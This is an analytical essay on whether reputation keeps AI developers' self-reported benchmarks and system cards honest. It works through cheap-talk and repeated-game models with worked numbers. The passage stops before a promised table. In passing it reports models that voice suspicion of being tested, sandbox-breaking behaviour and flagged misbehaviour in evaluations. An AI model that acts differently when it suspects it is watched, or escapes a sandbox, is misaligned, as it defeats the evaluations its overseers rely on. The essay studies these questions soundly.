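# Whether reputation keeps AI developers' published evaluations honest without outside verification

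## What is an AI developer reporting, and why is its word alone weak evidence?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test each model before they sell it and publish the results themselves. Customers, investors and governments act on those results, often before anyone outside the company can check them. The developer gains when the results look good, but its reputation is one reason to believe them anyway. Reputation here means the audience's current belief, drawn from the developer's record, that it is honest, competent or unbiased. A company that wants to sell its next model has something to lose if people discover that it misdescribed the last one. Economists have studied this argument for decades, mostly in markets other than AI, and it holds only if the dealings recur, the truth comes out often enough, and the audience starts from suitable beliefs.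 This section first considers how far a developer's word can be trusted without reputation.

### What developers publish

The most familiar claim is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of problems that a model solves. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, catalogued the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were each highlighted by only one developer, so a buyer comparing two rival models often finds no common test. The researchers also think the highlighted scores are unlikely to reflect everything a developer ran, so a developer could give a slanted picture by choosing which accurate scores to publish.

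A system card is a longer and more sober document, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, fills more than 200 pages and covers seven areas. Some of the tests concern dangerous capabilities. Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announced the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its own rules. System cards also contain safety findings, which are observations of how the model behaves. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and it drew roughly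 half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

Business buyers, rival developers and governments all use these claims. Buyers rely partly on analysts when deciding what to deploy, and Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* repeats the scores OpenAI reported. Anthropic generally takes its numbers for other companies' models from what those companies published or from public leaderboards. Governments may decide how a model is released. Before launching GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI showed the US government what the models could do, and at the government's request it first released them to a small group of trusted partners.

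The developer knows more than any of these readers. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, some of them on intermediate versions of the model that customers cannot buy. OpenAI built some of its safety tests from its own users' conversations. The developer also judges what the results mean. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data on each risk and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a threshold, without saying what higher number would have changed the decision. Both companies have also published plain mistakes that readers of the original pages could not have spotted. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, nineteen days after publication because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Anthropic (2026) corrected an earlier card in which it had described a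 grading change that the published runs did not yet include. Both companies deserve credit for making these corrections.

A developer can report its test results honestly and still be wrong, because tests can be misleading. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's November models voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes the models' behavior in real use harder to predict.

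### Sender, receiver and beliefs

*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) sets out game theorists' standard model for this kind of situation. A sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender picks a message, the receiver reads it and acts, and the payoffs of both depend on the action and on the truth. Here the sender is the developer, who sees a test result and publishes a report, and the receiver is the audience, who then buys, invests, grants permission or declines. To cover reputation, the basic model needs one more step, in which an outcome (later evidence of whether the report was true) may or may not reach the audience.

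The audience comes to the report with a prior, a belief it held beforehand, and in fact with two of them. Its prior about the model is the probability it gives to the model's being safe. Its prior about the developer is the probability it gives to dealing with an honest developer, one that always reports what it found, and not with a strategic developer, one that reports truthfully only when this pays. The two can come apart, since a reader may think well of a company and still doubt its latest product. On reading the report, the audience revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

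P(safe | report) = P(report | safe) × P(safe) ÷ [P(report | safe) × P(safe) + P(report | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

Under Bayes' rule, a message changes the audience's beliefs only if one kind of sender is more likely to send it than another. If developers of unsafe models publish a sentence as often as developers of safe ones, reading it should not change the audience's estimate of whether a model is safe. An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody can gain by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs, and the audience's beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

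*Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines cheap talk as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. A costly signal is an action that reveals something about the sender because it would cost a dishonest or unsafe sender more than an honest or safe one. Sobel's leading example, from the economist Michael Spence, is education. Employers can infer something about a worker's ability from a degree, as long as able people find degrees easier to earn. A warranty works the same way for goods, because the maker of bad ones expects to pay out more often.

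With verifiable disclosure, the sender can hold evidence back but cannot fake it. Sobel imagines a pianist who wants to prove her skill. By playing, she can show that she is at least that good, but not that she is no better, because the listener may suspect her of playing badly on purpose. For the same reason, an AI developer can back claims about a model's abilities with evidence more easily than reassurances about its safety. It can prove that a model is able to write a program by letting people watch it do so, but it has no equally simple proof that the model is unable to help build a weapon or will never misbehave. OpenAI made a similar point when it revised the Astra card, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

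A false statement in a system card may carry a penalty, so a system card is not pure cheap talk. Anthropic, for example, lists Californian and European rules that its reporting has to satisfy. Pure cheap talk is still the right starting point, because it isolates how much evidence a developer's word provides by itself.

### One report about one model

Suppose the audience thinks a new model is safe with probability 0.6. The developer has run a perfect test and knows whether it is. The developer earns 1 if the audience adopts the model and 0 otherwise, whether or not the model is safe. The audience gains 1 from adopting a safe model, loses 2 from adopting an unsafe one, and gets 0 if it declines. If the audience thinks the model is safe with probability m, its expected gain from adopting is m − 2(1 − m), or 3m − 2, so it adopts only when m is at least two-thirds. At 0.6 the expected gain is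 −0.2, so without more information the audience declines.

If the audience took the statement "it is safe" at face value, a developer would make a profit of 1 by publishing it and nothing by publishing "it is unsafe". A developer with an unsafe model would therefore publish "it is safe" too. When both kinds of developer do so, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model is safe as 0.6 × 1 ÷ (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6. This is the same as before the statement, so the audience declines to adopt the model. Better wording does not help, because if any message won adoption more often than the others, every developer would send it.

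Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. The audience rightly ignores the message, so the sender has no reason to make it informative. Sobel shows that talk cannot change which action the receiver takes whenever every type of sender ranks the receiver's possible actions in the same order. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, lists a sender who always wants a yes as one of the cases where every equilibrium is uninformative.

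The developer also loses when the audience can't trust its report. Six times in ten the model is safe and both sides would gain from its adoption, but the audience doesn't adopt it because the developer has no believable way to say it is safe. A developer with a safe model therefore has its own reasons for wanting its word to count. If the audience lost only 1 instead of 2 from adopting an unsafe model, it would adopt on its prior alone. The report would still have no effect, and four in ten adopted models would be unsafe.

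So far, the audience has assumed that the developer is strategic. Suppose instead that it thinks the developer is equally likely to be honest or strategic. It then expects to hear "it is safe" about an unsafe model only half the time, so hearing it raises the audience's belief that the model is safe from 0.6 to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75. That is above two-thirds, so the audience adopts the model. It does so only because its belief about the developer has changed, and that belief is what a reputation for honesty consists of. A strategic developer benefits from this reputation too, because it says "it is safe" every time and the audience adopts its model.

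Such a prior need not be naive. Farrell and Rabin (1996) remark in *Cheap Talk* that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. It is less clear whether this also applies to a company with a product launch at stake.

### When interests partly coincide

The example is extreme because its developer wants adoption whatever its model can do. Farrell and Rabin describe a worker, Sally, whose employer must give her either a demanding job or an easy one. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth about her ability and the employer believes her. If she wants the demanding job regardless, perhaps because it pays better, she claims high ability whether or not she has it, so the employer learns nothing from her claim. AI developers usually fall between these two cases. A customer who gives a model work it cannot do will complain or cancel, so the developer wants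 to exaggerate somewhat, but not without limit.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much truth gets through in such cases. In its standard example, t is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here t can stand for how good the model is at some task, and a for how heavily the customer comes to rely on it. The customer's payoff is −(a − t)², which is highest when reliance matches quality. The developer's payoff is −(a − t − b)², so it would like reliance to exceed quality by an amount b, the bias.

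Exact honesty cannot last here. If the customer believed every figure, the developer would add b to it; the customer would learn to subtract b, and the developer would add more. What can last is a report that names only a range. Cut the scale into intervals at the points t₁, t₂ and so on, and let the developer say which interval the truth lies in. The customer then relies on the model to the degree given by the interval's midpoint. A developer whose model sits exactly on a cut must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, which means that its ideal, tᵢ + b, lies halfway between the two midpoints:

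tᵢ + b = ½ × [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2]

This rearranges to tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. Since the lengths must add up to 1, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. For a bias of 0.05, the maximum is three intervals, with cuts at 2/15 and 7/15. The table gives the most informative equilibrium for several values of b, with the share of the customer's initial uncertainty (the variance of t) that the report removes.

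| Bias b | Distinct messages | Cuts | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

A modest conflict of interest thus leaves talk quite useful, and a larger one ruins it well before the two sides become enemies. The lengthening of the intervals has a consequence of its own, which is that the best news is the vaguest. At a bias of 0.05 the top message covers more than half the scale, while the bottom one confines the truth to the lowest 13%. An admission of weakness tells the customer more than praise does. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and repaired it; the theorem stands.)

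The verdicts in system cards look coarse. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", where it had earlier written "very low". This coarse wording isn't good evidence that the theorem applies, because nobody can measure such a risk precisely anyway. Still, a more precise figure would deserve little extra trust without evidence to support it.

Even when a speaker and an audience have the same interests, there is a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information, because a speaker has no reason to send meaningful messages to an audience that ignores them all. Farrell and Rabin call this outcome absurd between people who share a language, which seems right.

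A seller's comparison of its own products can be credible even when its general praise for them is not. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and does not mind which one the buyer takes. The value of each good to the buyer, and the value of buying neither, are random numbers between 0 and 1. If the seller says which good is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the seller has no motive to lie because it earns the same from either good. By this logic, "use our larger model for programming" is more credible than "our models are excellent". Wolitzky doubts that the result would hold if the seller's preferences changed slightly, and a developer that earns more from its larger model is not indifferent to which one the buyer chooses.

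### What counts as verification

So far the audience has had only the report and its own prior beliefs to judge by. It can get further evidence in several ways, which affect the developer's incentives differently.

External verification is a check of the developer's report by someone the developer does not control, who has enough access to find out if it is false. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the research group METR and another outside tester, Frontier Design, all examined the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. Their work verifies a particular claim in the system card only if they tested that claim and could have shown it to be wrong. Anthropic's overall "low" rating also draws on its own monitoring of training and review of internal transcripts. Outside findings can still challenge a developer's conclusions. Mowshowitz points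 to METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3, and argues that Anthropic cannot square this with its decision that the model had not crossed the company's own threshold for autonomous research.

Evidence about a report's accuracy may also emerge without anyone setting out to check it, as when a model fails for a customer, an incident becomes public, or an employee talks. Anthropic, for example, moved its rating from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. Such evidence comes late or never, and there is far more of it for some claims than for others. Buyers find out within a day if a model cannot program, but an underestimate of catastrophic risk may become apparent only when a catastrophe happens.

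Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it, most simply by rerunning a public benchmark. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model would hand cybersecurity queries over to a weaker one, and many people doubted it. Information Age's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public* reports that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tried the model on multi-step hacking tasks and found that it behaved "exactly as Anthropic's announcement says it should". But outsiders can test only what customers can use. OpenAI reported a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Concerned that the test's contents might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI then built an internal version from 20 newer flaws and ran Astra in a configuration that ordinary users do not get. Outsiders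 cannot simply repeat that experiment. Even when a rerun is possible, somebody has to do the work, and the result comes too late for whoever adopted the model on the first day.

Reputation can keep a developer honest only if some evidence about its reports appears later. If no outcome ever appeared, the audience might grow suspicious of a developer that published only good news, but it would react the same way to a true "it is safe" as to a false one, so the developer would gain nothing by telling the truth. The claim that reputation keeps developers honest without verification must therefore mean that nobody outside checks the report before people rely on it, and that the developer is held back by what people may find out afterwards. How strongly this holds it back depends on how much future business it stands to lose.

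## When do future dealings make a false report not worth it?

Suppose a developer publishes one report per period, where a period is the time from one model to the next. While the audience trusts its reports, the developer earns v more per period than it would without that trust. A false report brings a one-time gain g. With probability p, the audience discovers the falsehood before the next report and never trusts the developer again; otherwise it never finds out. The developer values a payoff next period at δ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1.

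### The basic condition

An honest developer collects v in every period, which is worth v + δv + δ²v + … = v/(1 − δ) today. A developer that lies once and then goes back to honesty collects v + g now, and with probability 1 − p it keeps its later income too. Honesty pays if

v/(1 − δ) ≥ v + g + δ(1 − p)v/(1 − δ)

Taking v from both sides and collecting terms gives

g ≤ δpv/(1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the chance of discovery multiplied by today's value of all future trust. With v = 10, δ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, it equals 45, so the developer stays honest unless a lie would gain it more than four and a half periods' worth of trust. If the chance of discovery drops to 0.05, the bound drops to 4.5. An impatient developer with δ = 0.5 has a bound of only 5 even when p is 0.5. The bound is the same for a developer that plans to lie in every report until the audience notices, so for now the number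 of planned lies does not matter.

The best-known economic account of this condition is Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). In their model, firms promise high quality, no court enforces the promise, and managers don't value honesty for its own sake. If a firm cheats one customer, all customers know by the next period. Even so, if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, every firm cheats, because it has no future profit to lose. Firms deliver high quality only if customers pay a premium large enough that continuing to earn it is worth more than cheating once. The premium must be even larger if new customers haven't heard about the cheating or old ones forget it.

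So v is the profit that trust brings, which may be much less than revenue. If a developer's customers test every model themselves and would buy regardless of what the system card said, the developer may have large sales but a small v. A price war between developers with similar models would also shrink v.

Adding a penalty for lying to the loss of trust raises the bound by p times the penalty's present value. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models a similar situation in which developers choose between safe and unsafe systems, and users decide when to adopt them and how often to monitor. In that model, strong penalties for unsafe releases make safe development more attractive in the long run, while weak penalties let unsafe development persist or even take over.

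### False alarms and late discoveries

The audience can also condemn a developer that did not lie. OpenAI's misconfigured runs of HealthBench produced wrong figures, and a suspicious reader could have taken them for deliberate ones. Let f be the probability, in each period, that the audience wrongly condemns an honest developer, and let p now be the probability that it condemns one that has lied. An honest developer's prospects are then worth H = v + δ(1 − f)H, which gives H = v/(1 − δ(1 − f)). Lying raises the chance of losing those prospects by p − f, so the condition becomes

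g ≤ δ(p − f)v/(1 − δ(1 − f))

At δ = 0.9, p = 0.5 and f = 0.05, the bound falls from 45 to about 28, mostly because H drops from 100 to 69. A developer that expects to lose its reputation eventually, whatever it does, has less reason to protect it. If each report carries a 5% risk of being wrongly condemned, an honest developer is more likely than not to have been condemned by its fourteenth report.

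A stricter standard of proof can therefore help even though it lets more liars escape. If the audience demands better evidence, so that p falls to 0.4 and f to 0.01, the bound rises to about 32. The audience could also withdraw its trust for only ten periods. With the original error rates, this lowers the bound to about 20 but raises an honest developer's prospects from 69 to 77, so it is better if the temptation never exceeds 20. In *Test-then-Punish* (2026), each player keeps testing whether the other is acting as agreed, and starts punishing only when the test detects a deviation. One of the paper's tests limits the chance of a false punishment over the whole infinite future and still detects a real deviation in finite time. With a fixed 5% chance per period, a false punishment would eventually be certain. Benchmark scores might supply the run of comparable observations that such tests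 need, but one-off judgements about catastrophic risk would not.

The audience may also discover a lie late. Suppose it still has an even chance of discovering each false report, but does so only just before the fifth report after it. The loss then starts five periods after the lie instead of one, and the bound on a single lie is δ⁵pv/(1 − δ), or about 29.5.

However, a developer that has lied once can keep lying until it is caught. It publishes five false reports before the first can come to light, and it has less to lose from the later ones because it may be about to lose the audience's trust anyway. If it lies every time until the audience catches it, it collects v + g for the equivalent of 4.63 periods at today's value. Honesty is worth 100, so lying is worth more when (10 + g) × 4.63 exceeds 100, or when g is above about 11.6. The delay cuts the bound on g to roughly a quarter of what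 it was, though every lie is as likely to come out as before.

Enough patience can make up for a delay of this kind, as Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) proved in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*. They divide the game into separate threads. In the example, the first, sixth and eleventh reports would form one thread, the second, seventh and twelfth another, and the audience would judge each report only by earlier ones in its own thread. By the time a thread's next report arrives, any evidence about the last one has arrived too. Each thread therefore works like a game without delay, but with a discount factor of δ⁵, which is only 0.59 when δ is 0.9. For each thread's discount factor to be 0.9, δ would have to be about 0.98. Customers are unlikely to judge a developer's reports in five separate threads, but the proof shows what is possible in principle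 and how much patience it takes. The paper also covers delays without an upper limit and a small chance that the evidence never arrives, but not the case in which it usually never arrives.

### Patience, deadlines and races

AI developers release models often, which raises δ because little time passes between reports. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and was on version 5.2 by November. But a developer also earns less profit in a shorter period. If δ = 0.9 and v = 10 for yearly releases, then δ is about 0.95 and v about 5 for releases every six months. At p = 0.5, this raises the bound only from 45 to 46. Frequent releases discourage lying more by reducing g, since a false claim about a model earns money mainly until its successor replaces it.

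They may also leave less time to find anything out. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, separated these effects for partners who observe each other imperfectly. A lower interest rate, meaning more patience, always widens the scope for cooperation. When the interest rate is already low, shortening the period over which the partners' actions stay fixed narrows that scope, and reporting the accumulated evidence sooner narrows it too. Earlier reporting does this because someone who judges a large batch of evidence at once makes fewer mistakes than someone who reacts to each piece.

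Growth strengthens the incentive to be honest. If the value of trust grows by 5% per period, the bound rises from 45 to about 86, so a fast-growing developer has more to lose than one with the same current profits and no growth. The risk of failure weakens the incentive, because a developer that may go bankrupt or permanently lose its place in the market should discount future income by the chance that it won't be there to collect it. With a 20% chance of failure in each period, a δ of 0.9 falls to 0.72 and the bound falls to about 13.

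Reputation does even less to keep a developer honest when everyone knows which report will be its last. The developer has no later trust to lose, so it will lie in that report if lying benefits it, and the audience will expect this and ignore the report. The second-to-last report then can't affect how the audience treats the last one, so the developer has no reason to be honest there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier report. This argument requires everyone to know the end date and to be sure that the developer is strategic. A little doubt about whether the developer is strategic changes the result, because the audience can then learn from its record.

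A report published during a race for a decisive prize resembles a final report. Suppose developers believe that whoever leads after the next release will keep the market for good. If a false report raises a developer's chance of winning a prize worth 500 by ten percentage points, it adds 50 to g, which alone exceeds the bound of 45. The bound should also be lower here, because a winner may no longer need anyone's trust and a loser may have no business left to protect. This can affect what developers publish even if they are wrong to believe the race is decisive.

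A funding round has a milder effect, because it raises g only temporarily. If g is normally 20 but reaches 60 in the months before a round, a developer with a bound of 45 will report honestly for years and then lie when investors are reading most closely. Investors can therefore infer little about that report from the developer's clean record in ordinary times.

### Honesty is only one of the equilibria

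Even a very patient developer won't necessarily be honest. The babbling equilibrium of the single report remains an equilibrium when reporting is repeated, at any δ, because an audience that ignores every report, whatever the record, gives the developer no trust to lose. Folk theorems in game theory show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. These outcomes include honest reporting and many worse ones.

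People do not reliably reach an honest equilibrium, even when one is available. In *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, Wilson and Vespa (2020) had pairs of subjects play a repeated game in which a sender knew whether an investment was good or bad and advised a receiver. Honesty was an equilibrium, but play came closer to babbling, in which the advice carries no information. In the later rounds of the experiment, senders who stayed with the same receiver admitted that a bad investment was bad only 26% of the time (Wilson and Vespa, 2019, *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*). Over the whole experiment, they did not do significantly better than senders who kept meeting strangers. When the pairs could chat before starting, senders admitted that a bad investment was bad 80% of the time.

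The payoffs help explain this. A sender earned 1 if the receiver invested fully, 1/3 if the receiver invested partly and nothing otherwise. Good and bad investments were equally likely, and δ was 3/4, so a sender who loses the receiver's trust loses δ/(1 − δ) = 3 times what that trust is worth per round. If receivers respond to honest advice in the way that is best for themselves, investing fully on good news and not at all on bad, an honest sender averages 1/2 per round. Under babbling, the receiver always invests partly and the sender gets 1/3. Trust is then worth 1/6 per round, and a sender who lies about a bad investment gains 1 now and loses 3 × 1/6 = 1/2 later, so the sender lies. If the receiver instead invests partly after bad news, an honest sender averages 2/3. A lie then gains only 2/3 and loses 3 × 1/3 = 1, so the sender does better by being honest.

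Wilson and Vespa call this concession an information rent, and blame the poor results without chat on the pairs' failure to coordinate on how to share the gains from honesty. About three-quarters of the chats mentioned the concession, but few of those spelled out any punishment for breaking the deal. An AI developer's customers face a similar choice. If they leave whenever the developer admits a weakness in a system card, the developer has little reason to admit one.

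### Punishments the audience would rather forgive

The basic condition assumes that the audience will carry out its threat. Doing so may hurt the audience too, because a customer who stops believing a developer loses the useful information in its later reports. After a lie comes out, both sides might prefer to start again, and a developer that expects this has less to fear from lying.

Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, worked out how much honesty survives when players can renegotiate after a lie. In their model, a sender and a receiver face a new, unrelated decision in each period, and the truth comes out afterwards. The threat never to believe a liar again supports full honesty in the usual way. But the paper also requires equilibria to be weakly renegotiation-proof, which means that the players never reach a point where both would do better by switching to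 what the same equilibrium prescribes after some other history. The threat fails this test, because after a lie both players would rather return to honesty and trust.

Their main theorem is that, under this requirement, the receiver's payoff always stays at least a fixed amount below its best possible level, however patient the players are. This is because the receiver will carry out a punishment only if it does at least as well while punishing as it did before. If it was already getting its best possible payoff, it can match that only if the sender tells the truth and the receiver believes it. But a sender whom the receiver still believes can profit by lying again, so this does not punish the sender.

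In one example, a seller knows whether an item is good, which it is one time in three, and wants to sell it either way. The buyer earns 1 for each correct decision, which means buying a good item or declining a poor one. Without any information, the buyer always declines and averages 2/3. If the seller were always honest and the buyer always acted on the reports, the buyer would average 1. In the efficient renegotiation-proof equilibria, the buyer averages more than 2/3 but less than 5/6, losing at least half the benefit of honesty, because it buys more than a quarter of the items the seller truthfully describes as poor. If the seller lies, the buyer punishes it by no longer buying poor items and by sometimes refusing good ones that the seller truthfully recommends. Each refusal of a good item lowers both their payoffs by the same amount, but the buyer gains enough from declining poor items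 to do at least as well as before the lie.

Kivinen and Kuzmics also study a repeated version of Crawford and Sobel's game, in which the sender wants the receiver to rely on the product more than its quality warrants, by an amount b. In a single round, the receiver learns nothing from the sender's report once b reaches 0.25. With repetition and enough patience, the receiver can learn the product's exact quality at any b below 1, provided that the receiver relies on the product somewhat more than its quality warrants, by a little less than half of b. Either the sender reports truthfully and the receiver adds this extra reliance, or the sender exaggerates by that amount and the receiver knowingly acts on the exaggerated report. A benchmark score that everyone discounts slightly could be part of a stable arrangement of the second kind.

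The theorem assumes that the receiver has only one best action for each state of the world. If the receiver has two equally good actions and the sender dislikes one of them, the receiver can punish the sender without making itself worse off. Kivinen and Kuzmics give an example in which the sender then stays fully honest. A customer who can switch to an equally good model from a rival developer is in roughly this position, and has no reason to forgive. But close rivals also push prices down, as in Klein and Leffler's market, and a developer with small profits has less to lose when customers leave.

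## How does a track record build trust when some developers may be dishonest?

Trust unravels backwards from a known last report only if everyone is sure that the developer is strategic. Real audiences suspect that some companies would publish a bad result even if it hurt them and that others would not, and they use each company's record to guess which kind it is.

### A small doubt is enough

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors, one market at a time. If a competitor stays out, it gets 0 and the store earns more than 1. If it enters, the store can either accept it or start a price war. Accepting gives the store 0 and the competitor b, a number between 0 and 1. A price war costs the store 1 and leaves the competitor with b − 1. The store has no reason to fight the last competitor, because there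 are no later ones to deter. The last competitor therefore enters whatever happened before, so fighting the one before it would deter nobody either. The same reasoning applies back to the first market, so every competitor enters and the store never fights.

Kreps and Wilson then assume that competitors see a small probability that the store is a "strong" type that prefers fighting. This gives an ordinary store a motive to fight too, because accepting one competitor would prove that it was not strong, and all the later ones would enter. A competitor with n markets left, counting its own, stays out if the probability that the store is strong exceeds bⁿ. With b = 1/2 and a prior of 1/10 that the store is strong, competitors stay out until only three markets remain, however long the series is. Each halving of the prior brings the first entry forward by only one market, so even at a prior of 1/1000,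 competitors stay out until nine markets remain.

*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives an example that is closer to a developer and its customers. A board chooses between two candidates for a post in each of five terms. The first is always worth 0.5 to the board. The second is worth 1 if he does what the board wants and 0 if he does not, and the board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he is a good type who wants to do it anyway. If he is a bad type, he gets 3 from a term in which he goes against the board's wishes, 2 from one in which he follows them, and 1 from one in which the board chooses the other candidate.

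For a single term, the board would choose the safe candidate. Over five terms, there is an equilibrium in which it hires the doubtful candidate for the first four. The bad type behaves well in the first three terms, behaves well with probability one-half in the fourth, and misbehaves if hired for the fifth. The board learns nothing from the first three terms because both types act the same way. Good behaviour in the fourth term raises its belief that he is the good type from 1/3 to (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2.

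### Telling the truth until it matters

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, applied this thinking to information. A receiver must decide whether to trust a sender without knowing whether the sender is a friend, who shares the receiver's interests, or an enemy, who wants the receiver to get things wrong. In each period the sender learns a new fact and sends a message, the receiver acts on it, and the truth then comes out. As Morris (2001) explains in *Political Correctness*, Sobel assumed that the friend always tells the truth, and showed that the enemy sometimes tells the truth to invest in its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. Since a friend never lies, one lie permanently identifies the enemy. The enemy can therefore deceive a trusting receiver only once, and wants to do it when the stakes are high.

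In a version with two reports, the first has stakes of 1 and the second has stakes of W. The receiver assigns probability r to a message being true. It loses r² times the stakes if the message is a lie and (1 − r)² times the stakes if the message is true, and the enemy gains what the receiver loses. Once the receiver has caught the enemy lying, it sets r to 1/2 for every message, so the enemy gains a quarter of the stakes whatever it says.

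In the second report the enemy has no further use for its reputation, so it lies. If the receiver then believes with probability q, at least one-half, that the sender is a friend, the lie earns Wq². In the first report the enemy therefore compares two totals:

- lie now: r² + W/4
- tell the truth now: (1 − r)² + Wq²

With a prior of 0.5 that the sender is a friend, enemies in equilibrium sometimes lie and sometimes tell the truth in the first report. If they always told the truth, a true message would leave q, the probability that the sender is a friend, at 0.5. Telling the truth would then earn them no extra trust, so they would rather lie. If they always lied, a true message would raise q to 1, so they would rather tell the truth. When the second report matters about 4.27 times as much as the first (W ≈ 4.27), enemies tell the truth in the first 60% of the time. The overall chance of a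 true first report is then r = 0.8, a true message raises q to 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, and enemies get a total payoff of about 1.71 whether they lie or tell the truth in the first report. They tell the truth in that report only 32% of the time when the two reports matter equally, and 75% of the time when the second matters ten times as much. A better starting reputation strengthens the pattern of early honesty and later lying. With a prior of 0.8 and W at 4.27, enemies always tell the truth in the first report and always lie in the second.

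An AI developer is not its customers' enemy in this sense, because it benefits from selling them a good model. But a strategic developer has the same reason to save a lie for the report where lying would gain it the most.

### What a confirmed report proves

Suppose the audience initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to a developer being honest, and assumes that an honest developer always tells the truth while a strategic one does so 60% of the time. If an outcome confirms the first report, the probability that the developer is honest rises, by Bayes' rule, to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.625. After n confirmed reports it is 1/(1 + 0.6ⁿ), which is 0.74 after two reports and about 0.93 after five. A single exposed lie reduces it to zero, regardless of how many earlier reports were confirmed.

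This arithmetic assumes that strategic developers are equally tempted to lie in every report. If they tell the truth about minor matters 95% of the time, five confirmed reports on minor matters raise the estimated probability that a developer is honest from 0.5 to only 0.56. If they always tell the truth about minor matters, the probability stays at 0.5.

An audience's trust in a developer affects whether it should act on a major claim. Suppose the developer says that a new model is safe, a strategic developer would say so whether or not it was true, and the audience's prior probability that the model is safe is 0.6. If the audience believes with probability 0.93 that the developer is honest, it should adopt the model even if the harm from an unsafe model would be 20 times the benefit of a safe one. If that probability is 0.5, it should adopt the model only if the harm would be at most three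 times the benefit. Customers can check a claim about programming ability within days, so a developer would gain little from a false one. Years of accurate programming scores are therefore weak evidence for its statement that a model could not help anyone build a weapon. An unfavorable result published just before a funding round would be stronger evidence of honesty, because a strategic developer would probably have hidden it.

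People do not always make this allowance. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) had subjects play a game like Sobel's for 20 periods, in which the fifth period counted five times as much as any other. In the main version, one sender in five was a computer that always told the truth, and the rest were people who earned more the further the receiver ended up from the truth. Roughly 28% of the human senders told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth period, about twice the share that equilibrium play would produce. They earned more than senders who lied at other times, because most receivers who had seen no lie were not cautious in the fifth period.

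The receivers knew that human senders lied about half the time overall. After four true messages, a receiver who assumed that they lied half the time in every period would put the chance of facing a computer at 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁴) = 0.8. If all the human senders were waiting until the fifth period to lie, the correct figure would still be 0.2. Ettinger and Jehiel can explain the main results by assuming that three-quarters of the players reasoned in this coarse way.

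Raising the stakes gradually can help a track record build trust. In *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020), the party with suspect motives receives the advice rather than giving it, but the incentives are similar. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the best arrangement for both sides starts with small stakes and raises them over time. The larger the possible conflict, the smaller the starting stakes and the faster they grow. At each step the biased party is indifferent between taking advantage now and waiting, and it sometimes reveals its bias, so good behaviour is some evidence of good motives. Customers do something similar when they give a developer's models slightly more responsibility with each release. A sudden jump in responsibility would defeat the purpose, because every strategic developer would behave well until it came.

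### When an honest firm cannot prove itself

So far the honest sender has had no choices to make. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) lets it choose what to announce. An honest firm makes whichever announcement suits it best and then keeps its word, while an opportunistic firm may break it. In the paper's main example, the firm meets a new customer each period and privately learns whether high quality is cheap or expensive to produce in that period. It announces high or low quality, then chooses which to deliver while the customer decides whether to buy. Later customers learn whether it kept its word. The table gives the firm's payoff first and the customer's second.

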